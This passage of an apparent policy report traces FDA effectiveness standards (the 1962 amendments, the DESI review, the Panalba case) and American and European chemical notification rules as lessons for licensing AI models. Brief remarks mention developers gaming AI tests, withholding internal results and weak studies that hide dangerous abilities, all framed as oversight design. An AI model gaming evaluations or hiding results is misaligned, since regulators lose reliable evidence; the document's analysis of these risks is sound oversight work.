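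Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has since written about the idea of an FDA for AI, argues in his history *Reputation and Power* that reviewers used this opening to change how doctors and companies judged drugs. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in Reason, the regulators worked with a favoured group of university professors and company researchers, and large controlled studies replaced doctors' testimonials. A controlled study compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who take something else or nothing. Carpenter calls this influence conceptual power, which *Drug Kingpin*, a more critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, defines as the ability to shape an industry's methods, practices and jargon.

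The case of the drug Lutrexin supports Carpenter's account. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning recommended it for premature labour, threatened and repeated miscarriage, and painful periods. The FDA told the company that its studies were not well enough controlled to justify those claims, and urged it not to promote the drug for miscarriage. It still let the application take effect in 1953, because the law then allowed it to judge only safety. So FDA reviewers were already using the idea of a well-controlled study nine years before Congress wrote it into law.

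There is also good evidence that most of the files were poor. Louis Goodman, a pharmacologist who co-wrote a standard textbook, told senators that people who saw what even the best companies submitted were repeatedly dismayed by the "welter of anecdotal case reports and uncontrolled clinical studies". The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted his testimony in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). The agency received a lot of material, though. It let 9,457 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and the Supreme Court put the usual application at about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high.

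### The 1962 standard

Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee began investigating the drug industry in December 1959, but his reform bill was close to failure by the summer of 1962. In July, Washington Post reporter Mintz told the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. The subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill, according to an Asterisk review of Carpenter's book. The Kefauver-Harris amendments became law that October.

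Under the amendments, a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected. The agency had to approve or refuse each application within 180 days. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, by "substantial evidence". Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug had the effect its label claimed.

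The Senate Judiciary Committee had considered approving a claim only if most qualified experts accepted it, but rejected that test because experts would often disagree about drugs. Under the test it chose, a claim could pass over the objections of many experts if good studies supported it. The drug industry later argued that a drug could stay on sale if a substantial number of experts believed it worked. The Delaware court disagreed because the law required a particular kind of study rather than a body of expert opinion.

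Congress took the idea of requiring proof of effectiveness from clinical scientists. Charles May, a professor of paediatrics, told the subcommittee that doctors had trusted leeches for hundreds of years based on their impressions, and that high sales after vigorous promotion did not show that a drug was useful. Harry Dowling, who headed a university department of medicine, explained why researchers compared groups of patients and hid from both patients and doctors who got which treatment. Even the chairman of the manufacturers' association, Eugene Beesley of Eli Lilly, supported proof of effectiveness for new drugs. None of this testimony relied on patterns found in the FDA's files, except as examples of what to avoid.

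The law still did not explain what made an investigation adequate or well controlled. The FDA took until 1969 to write that down, and by then it was trying to apply the standard to thousands of drugs already in pharmacies.

### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

About 4,000 drugs that the FDA had let through on safety alone were still on the market. Congress gave their makers two years to find evidence of effectiveness, after which the FDA could withdraw any drug that lacked it. The agency was also receiving between 100 and 200 new applications and had no staff to spare, so in June 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the older drugs. The review ended in June 1969, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

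The National Academy of Sciences' Drug Efficacy Study divided 180 specialists into 30 panels of six, each covering one field of medicine. The Academy's report, *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, lists four sources the panels drew on: the company's written case for its drug, further evidence they requested from the company, the FDA's files, and medical literature that the panellists brought in themselves. The panels judged each claim on a label separately, so a drug labelled for pneumonia, bronchitis and skin infections needed three decisions.

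The panels examined about 16,500 claims, roughly four for each drug. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, and that only 434 drugs, about one in nine, were effective for everything their makers claimed. Yet the Delaware court reported that the panels rated only about 7% of the drugs ineffective, or ineffective as fixed combinations. Most received intermediate ratings, such as "probably effective", "possibly effective" or "effective, but" with a reservation, or were rated higher for some claims than for others.

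The gap between 7% and 70% is the most useful result for anyone planning to regulate from old data. For most drugs, the evidence was too weak to show whether the product worked, even though companies had been filing and publishing studies for up to 28 years. The panels could not fix those studies by reading them more carefully, since a comparison group missing in 1950 could not be added in 1967.

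The middle ratings also caused trouble, because the FDA had to approve or withdraw each drug and could not tell from a rating of "effective, but" which to do. The Academy's archive lists files from 1971 and 1972 on clarifying what the rating meant and re-reviewing the drugs that had received it, in one medical field after another. The panels had finished their work two years earlier. An AI agency that reported "moderate concern" about dozens of models would face the same problem if nobody had decided beforehand what that rating meant for a model's release.

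The final decisions took much longer than the reviews. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a recent legal analysis, dates the end of the programme to the early 1980s, after it had covered more than 3,400 drugs. By 1984, of 3,443 products, 2,225 had been found effective, 1,051 had been found not effective, and 167 were still pending. The companies' products fared much better than the claims the panels had reviewed, probably because a company could keep a drug by dropping the unsupported uses from its label or by running a proper trial. An archived 2022 copy of the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* page shows a few proceedings still open, sixty years after the law passed.

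### Panalba

The FDA had to decide what it would accept as proof in the case of Panalba, an antibiotic from the Upjohn Company of Michigan. Each capsule combined tetracycline, which works against many kinds of infection, with another antibiotic, novobiocin. The FDA certified Panalba as safe and effective in 1956, and Upjohn began selling it the next year. By 1969, some 23,000 American doctors prescribed it regularly, and they had prescribed more than 750 million doses. Panalba and Upjohn's related combinations brought in over $30 million a year, more than 12% of the company's drug sales, according to the Sixth Circuit's *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970).

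The Academy's panels on infectious disease objected that nobody had shown that the combination worked better than tetracycline alone, and that novobiocin added risks. Herbert Ley, the FDA commissioner, estimated that about one in five patients who took the novobiocin in Panalba would have an allergic or similar reaction. Most of these were rashes, but a few patients suffered severe liver damage or blood disorders. All 30 members of the five panels agreed that such combinations should come off the market.

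In December 1968 the FDA announced that it planned to withdraw the drug and asked Upjohn for evidence. Upjohn protested that 30 days was too short, and Ley gave it another 120 days. Upjohn and E. R. Squibb, which made a similar product, spent the extra time collecting almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors, Mintz reported. Some repeated phrases that the companies had suggested, and letters from doctors at one Illinois hospital were identical to letters from another hospital. The FDA received ten letters supporting its position.

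Ley told Upjohn that he would not accept testimonials. The company replied that it had no new data from controlled studies and that getting some would take about two years. But in March 1969 an FDA inspector searching its files in Kalamazoo found controlled studies that Upjohn had sponsored in 1960 and earlier and had not submitted, although FDA rules had required companies to send in such material in 1964 and 1966. In one of them, a double-blind trial (in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which drug), 50 people with pneumonia did no better on Panalba than on tetracycline alone. Other studies found that Panalba produced lower blood levels of each antibiotic than patients got by taking that antibiotic alone. Upjohn said it had held the studies back because "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from them.

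The best evidence about Panalba was missing from the government's files for years. Upjohn was legally required to supply it, but the agency learned that it existed only when an inspector went to look. An AI testing law that relied on developers to volunteer their internal results would have the same weakness, especially if the agency had no right to search for results it had not received.

Upjohn put forward 54 documents as substantial evidence. Ley found only three studies among them that had attempted a proper comparison. For example, he criticized one that compared Albamycin-T, a sister product with the same two antibiotics, with tetracycline alone in 143 patients with bronchitis. The key table covered only 123 of them, 63 on tetracycline and 60 on the combination. Nine of the combination patients had bronchitis for the first time, compared with three of the tetracycline patients. First-time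 bronchitis usually clears up more easily than the chronic kind, so the combination had been tested on an easier group.

Some hypothetical recovery rates show how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of first-time patients and 60% of chronic patients recover whichever drug they take. The expected recovery rate would be 61.4% in the tetracycline group and 64.5% in the combination group. Albamycin-T would look about three points better even though it worked no better. A regulator who had only the two overall rates could not see the mistake. Ley could see it because the paper happened to report how many patients in each group had been ill before, but he could not correct for it because 20 patients were missing.

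Upjohn also relied on laboratory studies, an experiment in mice, and above all the 750 million doses. Ley rejected the laboratory results because nobody had linked them to what happened in patients. He also did not accept long and widespread use as a substitute for a comparison. Most people with a throat or chest infection get better, so however many patients recovered on Panalba, doctors could not tell whether they would have recovered as well on tetracycline or on nothing.

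Upjohn asked for a full hearing where it could cross-examine the experts. In July 1969 a federal judge in Kalamazoo blocked the FDA's order until the agency had dealt properly with the company's objections. He was troubled that the FDA had refused to name the panel members, whom Upjohn's lawyer called "faceless judges". The Academy had insisted on keeping them anonymous to protect them from commercial pressure, and it did not publish their names until that month. In September Ley issued a final order ending the sale of Panalba and six related products.

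The Sixth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, upheld the order in 1970. It held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not, on their own, substantial evidence. It also agreed with Ley that a hearing would have been pointless, since "no amount of examination and cross-examination" could turn the company's documents into controlled trials. By then more than a year had passed since the first notice, and Upjohn had been able to keep selling because the FDA held off enforcing its order while the court considered the case.

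### From one case to a general rule

On the day Ley published his Panalba order, he also published a regulation that applied its reasoning to every other drug. The regulation defined an adequate and well-controlled study, and a company that could not point to one would not get a hearing. The FDA put the regulation into force at once, without inviting comments.

The Delaware court struck down the rule in January 1970, ruling that the FDA had changed its practice substantially and that federal law therefore required it to give notice and listen to objections first. The agency published nearly the same text as a proposal in February. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, another trade body, fifteen companies and one professor of pharmacology sent comments, and the FDA issued the final version on 8 May. The same court upheld it in October. Skipping the comment stage had delayed the rule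 by about eight months, and its substance hardly changed.

The 1970 regulation had five requirements:

- A study must state its objective clearly.
- It must select suitable patients, assign them to groups in a way that minimises bias, and make sure the groups are comparable in such things as age and severity of disease.
- It must explain how the researchers observed and recorded results, and what they did to prevent bias.
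- It must compare the treatment with a control by one of four recognised methods, which include a placebo, a drug already known to work, or the well-documented course of the disease without the new drug.
- It must summarise how the researchers analysed the data.

Uncontrolled studies could support a claim but not establish it alone, and isolated case reports did not count. The FDA could waive a requirement that made no sense for a particular study. The table lists these rules beside the five parts of a licensing criterion.

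| Part | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments | 1970 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Safety in the intended use | Safety, and the effect claimed on the label | Unchanged |
| Method | Not specified | Adequate and well-controlled investigations | Five requirements for a study's design and reporting |
| Threshold | The FDA's judgement of safety | Experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed | No numerical pass mark |
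| Evidence rule | Whatever the company filed, plus anything more the FDA asked for | Investigations by qualified experts | Uncontrolled studies only as support; no isolated case reports |
| Consequence | Sale goes ahead unless the FDA refuses | No sale of a new drug without approval | No hearing for a company without a qualifying study |

The threshold row has no number in it, unlike the 50-metre braking limit. Each company chose what to claim for its drug and tested that claim against a control group in its own trial. The regulation did not require a drug to cure a set share of patients, such as 70%, or to beat its rivals by some margin. The FDA could therefore judge a painkiller and an antibiotic by the same rule without putting them on a common scale. The British AI Security Institute's study of virus-recovery protocols also relied on a control group.

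The rule would be harder to copy into AI licensing than the design, because a careless study with too few participants usually hurts a drug company's case but could help an AI developer's. A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect, which a small trial can miss. An AI developer seeking a licence would want to show that its model does not help people build weapons, and a small study might well find no difference between people with and without the model even if it does help. A drug-style rule for AI would have to specify how small an effect the study must be able to detect, or it would favour the weakest studies. The FDA has the same difficulty when it looks for rare side effects.

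The Supreme Court considered the regulation in 1973, in the Lutrexin case. The Academy's panel had found the drug's claims inappropriate or unsupported, and the FDA had withdrawn it without a hearing. The Court upheld the FDA's power to do this whenever a company's papers plainly contained no study of the required kind. Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that drugmakers now had "full and precise notice" of the evidence they needed, and that the FDA could not do the job Congress had given it if it had to hold a hearing for every product the panels had questioned. He also agreed that the 1962 hearings had shown doctors' impressions to be "treacherous", however sincerely held.

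The Court's decision let the FDA settle the status of a drug and its copies in one proceeding, provided every manufacturer had a chance to be heard. Manufacturers had copied many of the original drugs without applying to the agency, and by 1969 there were an estimated five identical or similar drugs for every one with an application.

Most of the justices nevertheless thought Hynson's submission on Lutrexin justified a hearing, so they sent the case back to the agency. A clear rule had made it easy to dismiss companies with only letters and anecdotes, but it did not settle cases in which a company had real studies and the dispute was over whether they were good enough.

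### Did the old files produce the standard?

Drug regulators arguably derived their approval standards from filed data. FDA reviewers spent more than two decades reading applications and arguing with companies about studies, and the Lutrexin correspondence shows that they asked for better controls long before the law required them. Ley's regulation came directly from one such argument. Several of its requirements correspond to faults he had found in Upjohn's papers, such as uneven groups of patients and studies that lacked any comparison. Without bad studies to criticise, the agency might have written a vaguer rule, or one that missed common problems in trials.

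The other reading, that the files were nearly useless, explains more of the record. When the panels searched the old evidence for proof of effectiveness, they could not find it for 70% of the claims. Clinical researchers had developed controlled trials for their own purposes, and they persuaded Congress to require them. The September 1969 regulation described its principles as developed by the scientific community over a period of years. The manufacturers' association accepted the criteria as sound for new trials and mainly objected to applying them to old drugs. By the time of the Lutrexin case, nobody before the Supreme Court disputed that the criteria reflected established scientific practice, which made the rule much easier to defend.

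The two readings are compatible if reviewers learned from the files how studies fail but not much about which drugs worked. Similar experience would still help an AI regulator. Staff who had tested fifty models would know which tests developers can game, how much results shift when someone changes the prompts, and where companies tend to leave things out. But the FDA drew on an outside science that had already worked out what a fair test looked like. AI evaluation is much less settled on that question, so a regulator might have to develop the testing methods as well as the approval standard.

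As the FDA gained experience, it could also refuse an application and send the company away to do more work, and the next application might contain a better study. Under S. 2938 the developer would have no licence at stake, but the Energy Department would have the advantage of running the tests itself, which the early FDA lacked. If the department gave every model the same well-designed test from the start, it could avoid the worst defect of the drug files, that each company had chosen its own methods. Its results would then be more useful than the 9,457 drug applications were, provided the tests measured something a later licensing rule would need.

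Waiting also caused problems that better data would not have prevented. By the time the FDA had a standard, the unproven drugs were in thousands of pharmacies, companies depended on them for income, and doctors were used to prescribing them. The agency needed a special study, a Supreme Court ruling and more than a decade of proceedings to deal with them. Some of this would matter less for AI, since developers replace their models every few months and often withdraw old ones without opposition. But once thousands of people had downloaded a model's weights, no agency could recall it the way the FDA could order Upjohn to recall its stocks of Panalba.

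## How did chemical regulators use the data that notification brought in?

Before 1962, American drug companies chose which studies to send to the FDA, and nobody could repair the bad ones afterwards. Industrial chemicals allow a comparison with a system in which the regulator chooses the tests. The United States began requiring companies to notify a regulator of new chemicals in 1979, but it did not specify which tests had to come with the notice. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, began requiring notification in 1981 and did specify the tests.

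### American notices without required tests

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to regulate industrial chemicals such as solvents, dyes and the ingredients of plastics. Other laws cover drugs, food additives and pesticides, and pesticides have their own rules on sharing companies' data. A company that plans to make or import a new chemical must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. Under the original Act, the company could go ahead after the 90 days unless the agency had intervened.

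The notice must describe the chemical, how the company will make it, how much it expects to make, its intended uses and how people might be exposed to it. The company must also submit any test results it has, but the Act does not require it to run tests. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most included no test data at all. Tests could take over a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that did not test saved that money and had no bad results to report.

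The EPA could restrict a new chemical until the company supplied data. It first had to find that it lacked the information to judge the chemical, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in large quantities. By late 1992 the agency had reviewed more than 21,500 notices and taken protective action on over 1,800 chemicals, or about one in twelve, according to the final report of a joint project with the European Commission, which the EPA published in 1993. Sometimes the agency let a company start limited production and required tests only when output reached a set volume, which it chose so that profits would cover the cost of testing.

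After the review, the EPA had much less control. GAO found that companies did not have to correct the forecasts in their notices unless the agency had written a special rule for the chemical, which it did for only a small percentage. A company that had predicted 10 tonnes a year for one factory could later sell 1,000 tonnes for use in household cleaners without sending another notice. The agency also faced a heavier burden of proof when it tried to restrict chemicals already on sale. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out its asbestos phase-out for lack of "substantial evidence" (*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*), as GAO told Congress in 2009.

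### Predicting toxicity from structure

With so few test results, EPA scientists estimated a new chemical's toxicity from its molecular structure. Chemicals with similar structures often have similar effects, so they looked for a close relative that somebody had already tested. For example, they treat a new chemical built like acrylamide as a possible cause of cancer and nerve damage because of what they know about acrylamide and its relatives. They worry less if the molecule is very large, since large molecules do not easily get into the body.

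For some effects, reviewers can use a formula. The toxicity of many chemicals to fish depends on how readily they dissolve in a fatty solvent rather than in water, a ratio that chemists can measure or calculate. If a family of chemicals has no suitable formula and no tested relative, reviewers have to rely on their own experience.

A team of specialists made a first assessment of each notice and took it to a meeting to decide whether to drop the case, investigate further or move towards restrictions. By 2005 only about 20% of notices went on to a full review, so for most new chemicals the government relied mainly on the prediction and the company's forecasts of use and exposure. An AI regulator would do something similar if it judged a new model from its predecessor's scores and the amount of computing used to train it.

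### A fixed set of tests in Europe

The European directive of 1979 took effect in 1981. Anyone who wanted to sell more than one tonne a year of a new substance had to submit a standard package of test results called the base set. The base set covered physical properties, how quickly the substance broke down, the dose that killed laboratory animals, irritation of the skin and eyes, allergic reactions, damage to genetic material, the effects of 28 days of repeated doses, and short-term toxicity to fish and water fleas. The company could start selling 45 days after filing a complete dossier.

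Testing requirements increased with sales. At 10 tonnes a year the authorities could ask for further testing, and the company had to carry out one more package of tests at 100 tonnes and another at 1,000. A company therefore did not have to pay for the most expensive studies until its product was selling.

The test methods came largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In 1981 its members agreed on the mutual acceptance of data, which means they accept each other's test results if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules of good laboratory practice. A company that has tested a chemical on fish in France, for example, does not have to repeat the test for the Japanese authorities. The OECD also recommended a minimum set of tests before a chemical went on sale. By 1989 most members, with the notable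 exception of the United States, had schemes based on that idea, though the contents varied.

An OECD guideline specifies how to run a test and report the result, but each government decides what result is bad enough to act on. Of the five parts of a licensing criterion, the OECD countries agreed on the method without having to agree on the threshold or the consequence. This was probably easier than agreeing on all three, since a country could accept another's measurements without accepting its view of risk.

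The European Community set thresholds in its published rules for classifying dangerous substances. A substance was "very toxic" if a dose of 25 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight killed half the animals that swallowed it, and "toxic" if that took more than 25 but no more than 200 milligrams. The officials who wrote the joint report conceded that the precision of test results might be "more apparent than real", but thought it gave an effective basis for objective rules.

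A substance's class determined the warnings on its label and could trigger duties under other laws, such as strict limits on the use of carcinogens at work, but it did not determine whether the company could sell the substance. The Community's fixed tests and numerical cut-offs were therefore standards for labelling and handling. A regulator that used the same cut-offs to refuse permission to sell would have had to justify a much more serious consequence.

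The scheme was rigid because twelve national authorities ran it and any one of them could accept a dossier on behalf of the others, which left little room for individual judgement. The officials said the loss of flexibility was worth it for a system that had worked across twelve countries for more than ten years.

### Checking the predictions against the tests

In October 1989 an OECD workshop proposed comparing the two approaches. Without seeing the test results, the EPA would predict the properties of chemicals that European companies had already tested.

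Because European law kept the test data confidential, national authorities had to ask the companies for permission to share it, and 107 companies agreed. The organisers then removed chemicals that the Americans might already know about, which left 144 that companies had notified between 1983 and 1990. The EPA described its prediction methods to the Europeans in advance. In autumn 1991 the European Commission sent the agency each chemical's name, physical form and melting point, along with its use where the dossier described it adequately.

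EPA reviewers assessed the chemicals as if they had been submitted in ordinary notices, and delivered their predictions in March 1992. The Commission released the test results only in April. The two sides met in Berlin that October to compare the predictions with the results. The table lists how often they agreed, according to the EPA's conclusions.

| Property | Agreement between prediction and test |
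|---|---|
| Tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water | About 60%, within a factor of ten |
| Vapour pressure | 63%, within a factor of ten |
| Solubility in water | 68%, within a factor of ten |
| Whether the chemical breaks down easily | 93% |
| Short-term effects on health, including irritation | 78% to 88%, depending on the effect |
| Damage to genetic material | 94% |
| General toxicity after repeated doses | 57%, on a five-level scale of concern |
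| Short-term toxicity to fish | 82%, within a factor of ten |
| Short-term toxicity to water fleas | 71%, within a factor of ten |

Some of these figures look too favorable. For damage to genetic material, the predictions at first disagreed with the test results for 21 of the 144 chemicals, which would put agreement at 85%. The EPA's scientists argued that the European test had probably missed a real effect in 12 of those cases, because it was known to be insensitive to that kind of chemical. The 94% figure appears to count those 12 predictions as correct. The scientists may well have been right, but nobody reran the tests to check.

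The overall hit rate for breakdown was 93%, but GAO noted in its 2005 review of the study that the EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly and less good at identifying those that break down readily. An overall rate can be high despite this weakness if most of the chemicals break down slowly. If 90 out of 100 do, someone who predicted "slowly" every time would be right 90% of the time.

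The predictions were weakest for general toxicity, the damage that repeated doses do to the body. The EPA rated 27% of the chemicals as low concern when the 28-day animal study supported a higher level, and underrated another 3%. It overrated 14%. Most of the underestimates were by a single step on the scale, but they fit poorly with EPA officials' statement to GAO twelve years later that their models tended to err on the side of caution. The predictions did overestimate toxicity to fish slightly more often than they underestimated it.

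The study also exposed a weakness of fixed test batteries like the base set, which produce comparable results but cover only the dangers their designers thought to include. The reviewers predicted that 66 of 143 chemicals might have effects that the European tests did not cover. They suspected harm to the developing foetus in 32% of the chemicals, cancer in 23%, nerve damage in 15% and harm to fertility in 9%. Nobody could tell how many of these suspicions were correct, because no one had run tests for these effects. The European officials called this "a considerable source of disquiet".

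Some disagreements did not come from flaws in either approach. European companies tested the product as sold, which might contain impurities or solvent, while the Americans made predictions for the pure chemical. This difference helped explain many of the mismatches over vapour pressure and solubility. The sample was also unusual for the EPA's reviewers, with few polymers and more pesticides and drug ingredients than they normally saw.

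The Europeans were impressed by some of the predictions and considered allowing them in place of tests for breakdown. But they declined to replace the base set, and EPA's 1993 report also gives their reasons. They thought that a group of experts who had worked together for years in one agency might use the methods successfully, but that twelve authorities, soon to be sixteen, needed a method they could all apply in the same way. Classification also needed exact figures. For example, an estimate that a chemical's lethal dose is between 10 and 100 milligrams does not show whether it is above or below the 25-milligram line.

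One option raised was to let a prediction put a chemical in a danger class, but not let a company use a prediction to get a chemical out of one. The same asymmetry would make sense for AI models, because a quick test that finds a dangerous ability is useful evidence, while one that finds nothing may have been too weak.

### From confidential notices to published categories

The EPA used some of what it learned from notices to group similar chemicals into categories, which it published. As reviewers saw more chemicals of the same type, they found that they had the same concerns and wanted the same tests each time. The agency had over 35 categories by 1993 and now has 56, according to EPA's *Chemical Categories Used to Review New Chemicals under TSCA*.

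EPA reviewers propose a category after handling notices on similar substances. The agency checks whether the data behind the category are good enough and apply to other members of the family. It then writes a statement describing the molecular structure that puts a chemical in the category, the limits beyond which the concern no longer applies, and the tests it normally expects. The EPA sent industry a working version and encouraged companies to run those tests before filing.

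EPA's *TSCA New Chemicals Program (NCP) Chemical Categories* (2010) explains that, for its acid dyes category, the agency analysed over 200 dyes using published studies and confidential test results from notices. Some dyes with one or two acid groups per molecule were moderately or highly toxic to fish and other water animals, while those with three or more had low toxicity. A company can therefore tell quite a lot about how the EPA will view a new dye before submitting it, even though it cannot see the confidential data.

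The dyes also slowed the growth of algae, apparently by blocking light rather than by poisoning them. Officials still had to decide whether this was an unreasonable risk, and in 1988 senior officials concluded that it was not. They reasoned that algae grew back quickly once the dye was diluted, and that people who saw coloured water would complain to their local authorities, who would act. The agency now asks first for tests on fish and water fleas.

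Other categories began with much less evidence. In its 1990 statement on acid chlorides, the EPA cited toxicity results for only three substances and said it would keep requesting tests until it knew where the category's limits should be. New evidence can also shrink a category. The EPA used to control new acrylates, a family of chemicals used to make plastics, as a group over human health concerns. It stopped after an industry panel carried out tests under an agreement with the agency, and now assesses their health effects case by case.

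The agency points out that its categories cover the chemicals it has seen often enough to know what to expect, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. An AI testing programme would probably have the same bias, learning most about weaknesses that turn up in many models and least about a rare ability that appears in one.

Most of this is guidance, and the EPA still judges each notice individually. But its 1999 category for persistent chemicals that build up in living things sets numerical thresholds for action. If a chemical takes more than two months to lose half its quantity in the environment, and becomes more than 1,000 times as concentrated in fish as in the surrounding water, the agency's process calls for controls and further testing. If the figures exceed six months and 5,000 times, the company may not sell the chemical until test results justify it. The table compares this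 category with an ordinary notice and with the European scheme.

| Part | US notice under the 1976 Act | EPA category for persistent chemicals | European base set and classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Risk to health or the environment | Persistence, build-up in fish and toxicity | A fixed list of hazards |
| Method | None required; often prediction from structure | Named test guidelines, in three stages | Prescribed tests, mostly equivalent to OECD guidelines |
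| Threshold | "May present an unreasonable risk" | Two months and 1,000 times; six months and 5,000 times for a ban | Numerical cut-offs for danger classes, such as a lethal dose of 25 mg/kg |
| Evidence rule | Whatever the company already had | Measured results if a first prediction raises concern | The full base set above one tonne a year |
| Consequence | Production may start after 90 days unless the EPA acts | Controls and testing, or no sale until testing justifies it | Labels and duties under other laws |

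The middle column is close to a licensing criterion. It was probably easier to write than most because chemists can measure persistence and build-up with standard tests, and because the worst outcome is a ban that further testing can lift.

### What Europe's uniform results were good for

By the early 2000s, European companies had notified almost 3,900 substances, and the Commission held the results in one database. In *Skin irritation*, Hoffmann, Cole and Hartung (2005) used it to examine the standard rabbit test. A laboratory applies the chemical to the skin of three rabbits and scores redness and swelling from 0 to 4 after one, two and three days. European rules required the label "irritating to skin" if at least two rabbits had an average score of 2 or more for either effect. Fewer than one in ten of 3,121 chemicals needed the label.

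For each of the 2,327 chemicals with usable scores, the researchers then took the middle rabbit's average for redness or swelling, whichever was higher. Hoffmann (2005) gives the figures in *Evidence-based in vitro toxicology*, a doctoral thesis that includes the paper. Just below the cut-off of 2.0, 42 chemicals scored 1.3 and 39 scored 1.7. Exactly at the cut-off there were 107, more than the 78 at all higher scores combined. The three rabbits' scores also agreed more closely at the cut-off than the researchers had expected.

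Skin reactions alone would not produce such a jump. The researchers concluded that laboratory staff, who score redness by eye, tended to mark borderline chemicals up to 2, so more of them received a warning label. The staff erred on the side of caution. If a licence depended on the score and the developer ran the test, the pressure would be to mark borderline results as passes, so a regulator should look for a cluster of results just inside the pass mark.

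The database was less useful for measuring how reproducible the test was, but the researchers could estimate how much the result depended on which three rabbits a laboratory happened to use. They pooled the rabbits' scores for chemicals of similar strength, then drew three at random from each group 500,000 times to see how often the label would change. Irritants kept their label about 94% of the time, and non-irritants stayed unlabelled more than 99% of the time. Most of the mistakes were close to the cut-off, where about one in ten chemicals changed label.

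But companies had normally submitted one experiment per chemical, so the notified data could not show whether a repeat experiment, in the same laboratory or another, would give the same result. The researchers had to use a separate industry database, which held repeat experiments on 23 substances, with each repeat done in the same laboratory as the original. Twelve substances gave the same result every time, seven differed by one step on the scale and four by two steps or more. *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay* (2021) later drew on records for 990 substances, each tested at least twice. If a government tested every AI model only once, it would have comparable results but no measure of their reliability. It would have to pay a different team to repeat some of the tests.

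Notified results also helped to replace skin irritation tests on rabbits. According to the *ECVAM International Validation Study on In Vitro Tests for Acute Skin Irritation*, a committee screened about 3,500 notified chemicals and 1,600 from other sources to find 60 with reliable animal data. Researchers could then try new laboratory methods on these chemicals and compare the results with the animal data. The committee still had difficulty finding enough strong irritants of suitable quality. In an earlier phase, ECVAM, the European centre that validates alternatives to animal tests, had used 20 chemicals from the notification database. In July 2010 the OECD adopted a guideline for a test on reconstructed human skin (OECD, *In Vitro Skin Irritation*, 2010).

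In 1993 the European Commission also built on the uniform results, adopting general principles for assessing the risks of new chemicals that started from a substance's danger class. Officials could estimate a harmless concentration in water by dividing the base-set results by a safety factor, because a short test on a few species misses some effects. They could then compare this estimate with the concentration they expected in a river. If fish died at 10 milligrams per litre and the factor was 1,000, for example, an expected concentration above 0.01 milligrams per litre would be a reason for concern. This calculation needs a fish result for every chemical, which the Americans did not have.

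In 2006 the EU replaced the notification scheme with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Its annexes list the data a company must supply at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, the same steps as before. Some of the required data changed. The 28-day animal study, for example, moved from the one-tonne step to the ten-tonne step. Substances that companies had notified under the old directive counted as already registered. REACH also applied the annexes to older chemicals, including more than 100,000 that had been on the market before September 1981 and had been exempt from the base set.

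Under REACH, a company can make or sell a substance once the European Chemicals Agency has checked that its registration file is complete, without any finding that the substance is safe. Only substances on a list of very dangerous chemicals need authorisation, which is permission for a particular use. Even so, GAO found in a 2007 comparison that REACH required companies to develop more information than American law did. It also found that REACH made companies responsible for ensuring that their chemicals did no harm, whereas under American law the EPA generally had to show that a chemical was dangerous.

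Broadly, uniform data in Europe supported rules that many offices could apply, while patchy data in the United States supported the judgement of a small group of experts. But the European thresholds did not come from the data. The directive prescribed the tests before the first notices arrived, and Hoffmann and colleagues considered the three systems behind the newer global rules for skin irritation "equally arbitrary". The uniform results let others check, years later, how well a threshold was working and how it affected the measurements.

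### The 2016 reform

In June 2016 Congress rewrote the American law on new chemicals. Morris, who directed the EPA office in charge, explained in *New Chemical Review under Amended TSCA* (2017) that the agency now had to make one of five findings on every new chemical: that it presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that there is too little information to judge, that it will be made in quantities large enough to cause substantial exposure, or that it is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. Only the last finding lets the company proceed without restrictions. The EPA has to reach its finding before the chemical can enter commerce, as Safer Chemicals Healthy Families, a coalition of campaign groups, emphasised in its comments to the agency.

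The change came forty years after Congress created the notification system and turned it into something close to licensing. If the EPA does nothing, the chemical stays off the market. A company can no longer benefit from supplying too little information, because missing information is now a reason for restrictions.

However, Congress did not add a fixed set of tests, and the EPA still decides what information is enough for each chemical. In EPA (2019), a paper on how it makes its findings, the agency described weighing a chemical's hazards against people's exposure to it while avoiding unnecessary barriers to innovation. It amended its procedures in December 2024, partly to improve the quality of the information in companies' first submissions (EPA, *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2024). It also continues to write down its expectations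 for one family of chemicals at a time, and in February 2026 it published standard toxicity profiles for the metal oxides used in battery cathodes.

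## Can results be compared from one AI model to the next?

European regulators could compare chemicals because laboratories ran the same tests by the same methods. AI testing is much less standardized. Two teams can give a model identical tasks and report very different scores because they used different software, allowed more attempts, tested a version with different safeguards or marked the answers differently. The developer may also change the model after the test. A regulator that licenses one developer and refuses another has to show that the models differed, not only the way they were tested.

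### Set-ups, effort and attempts

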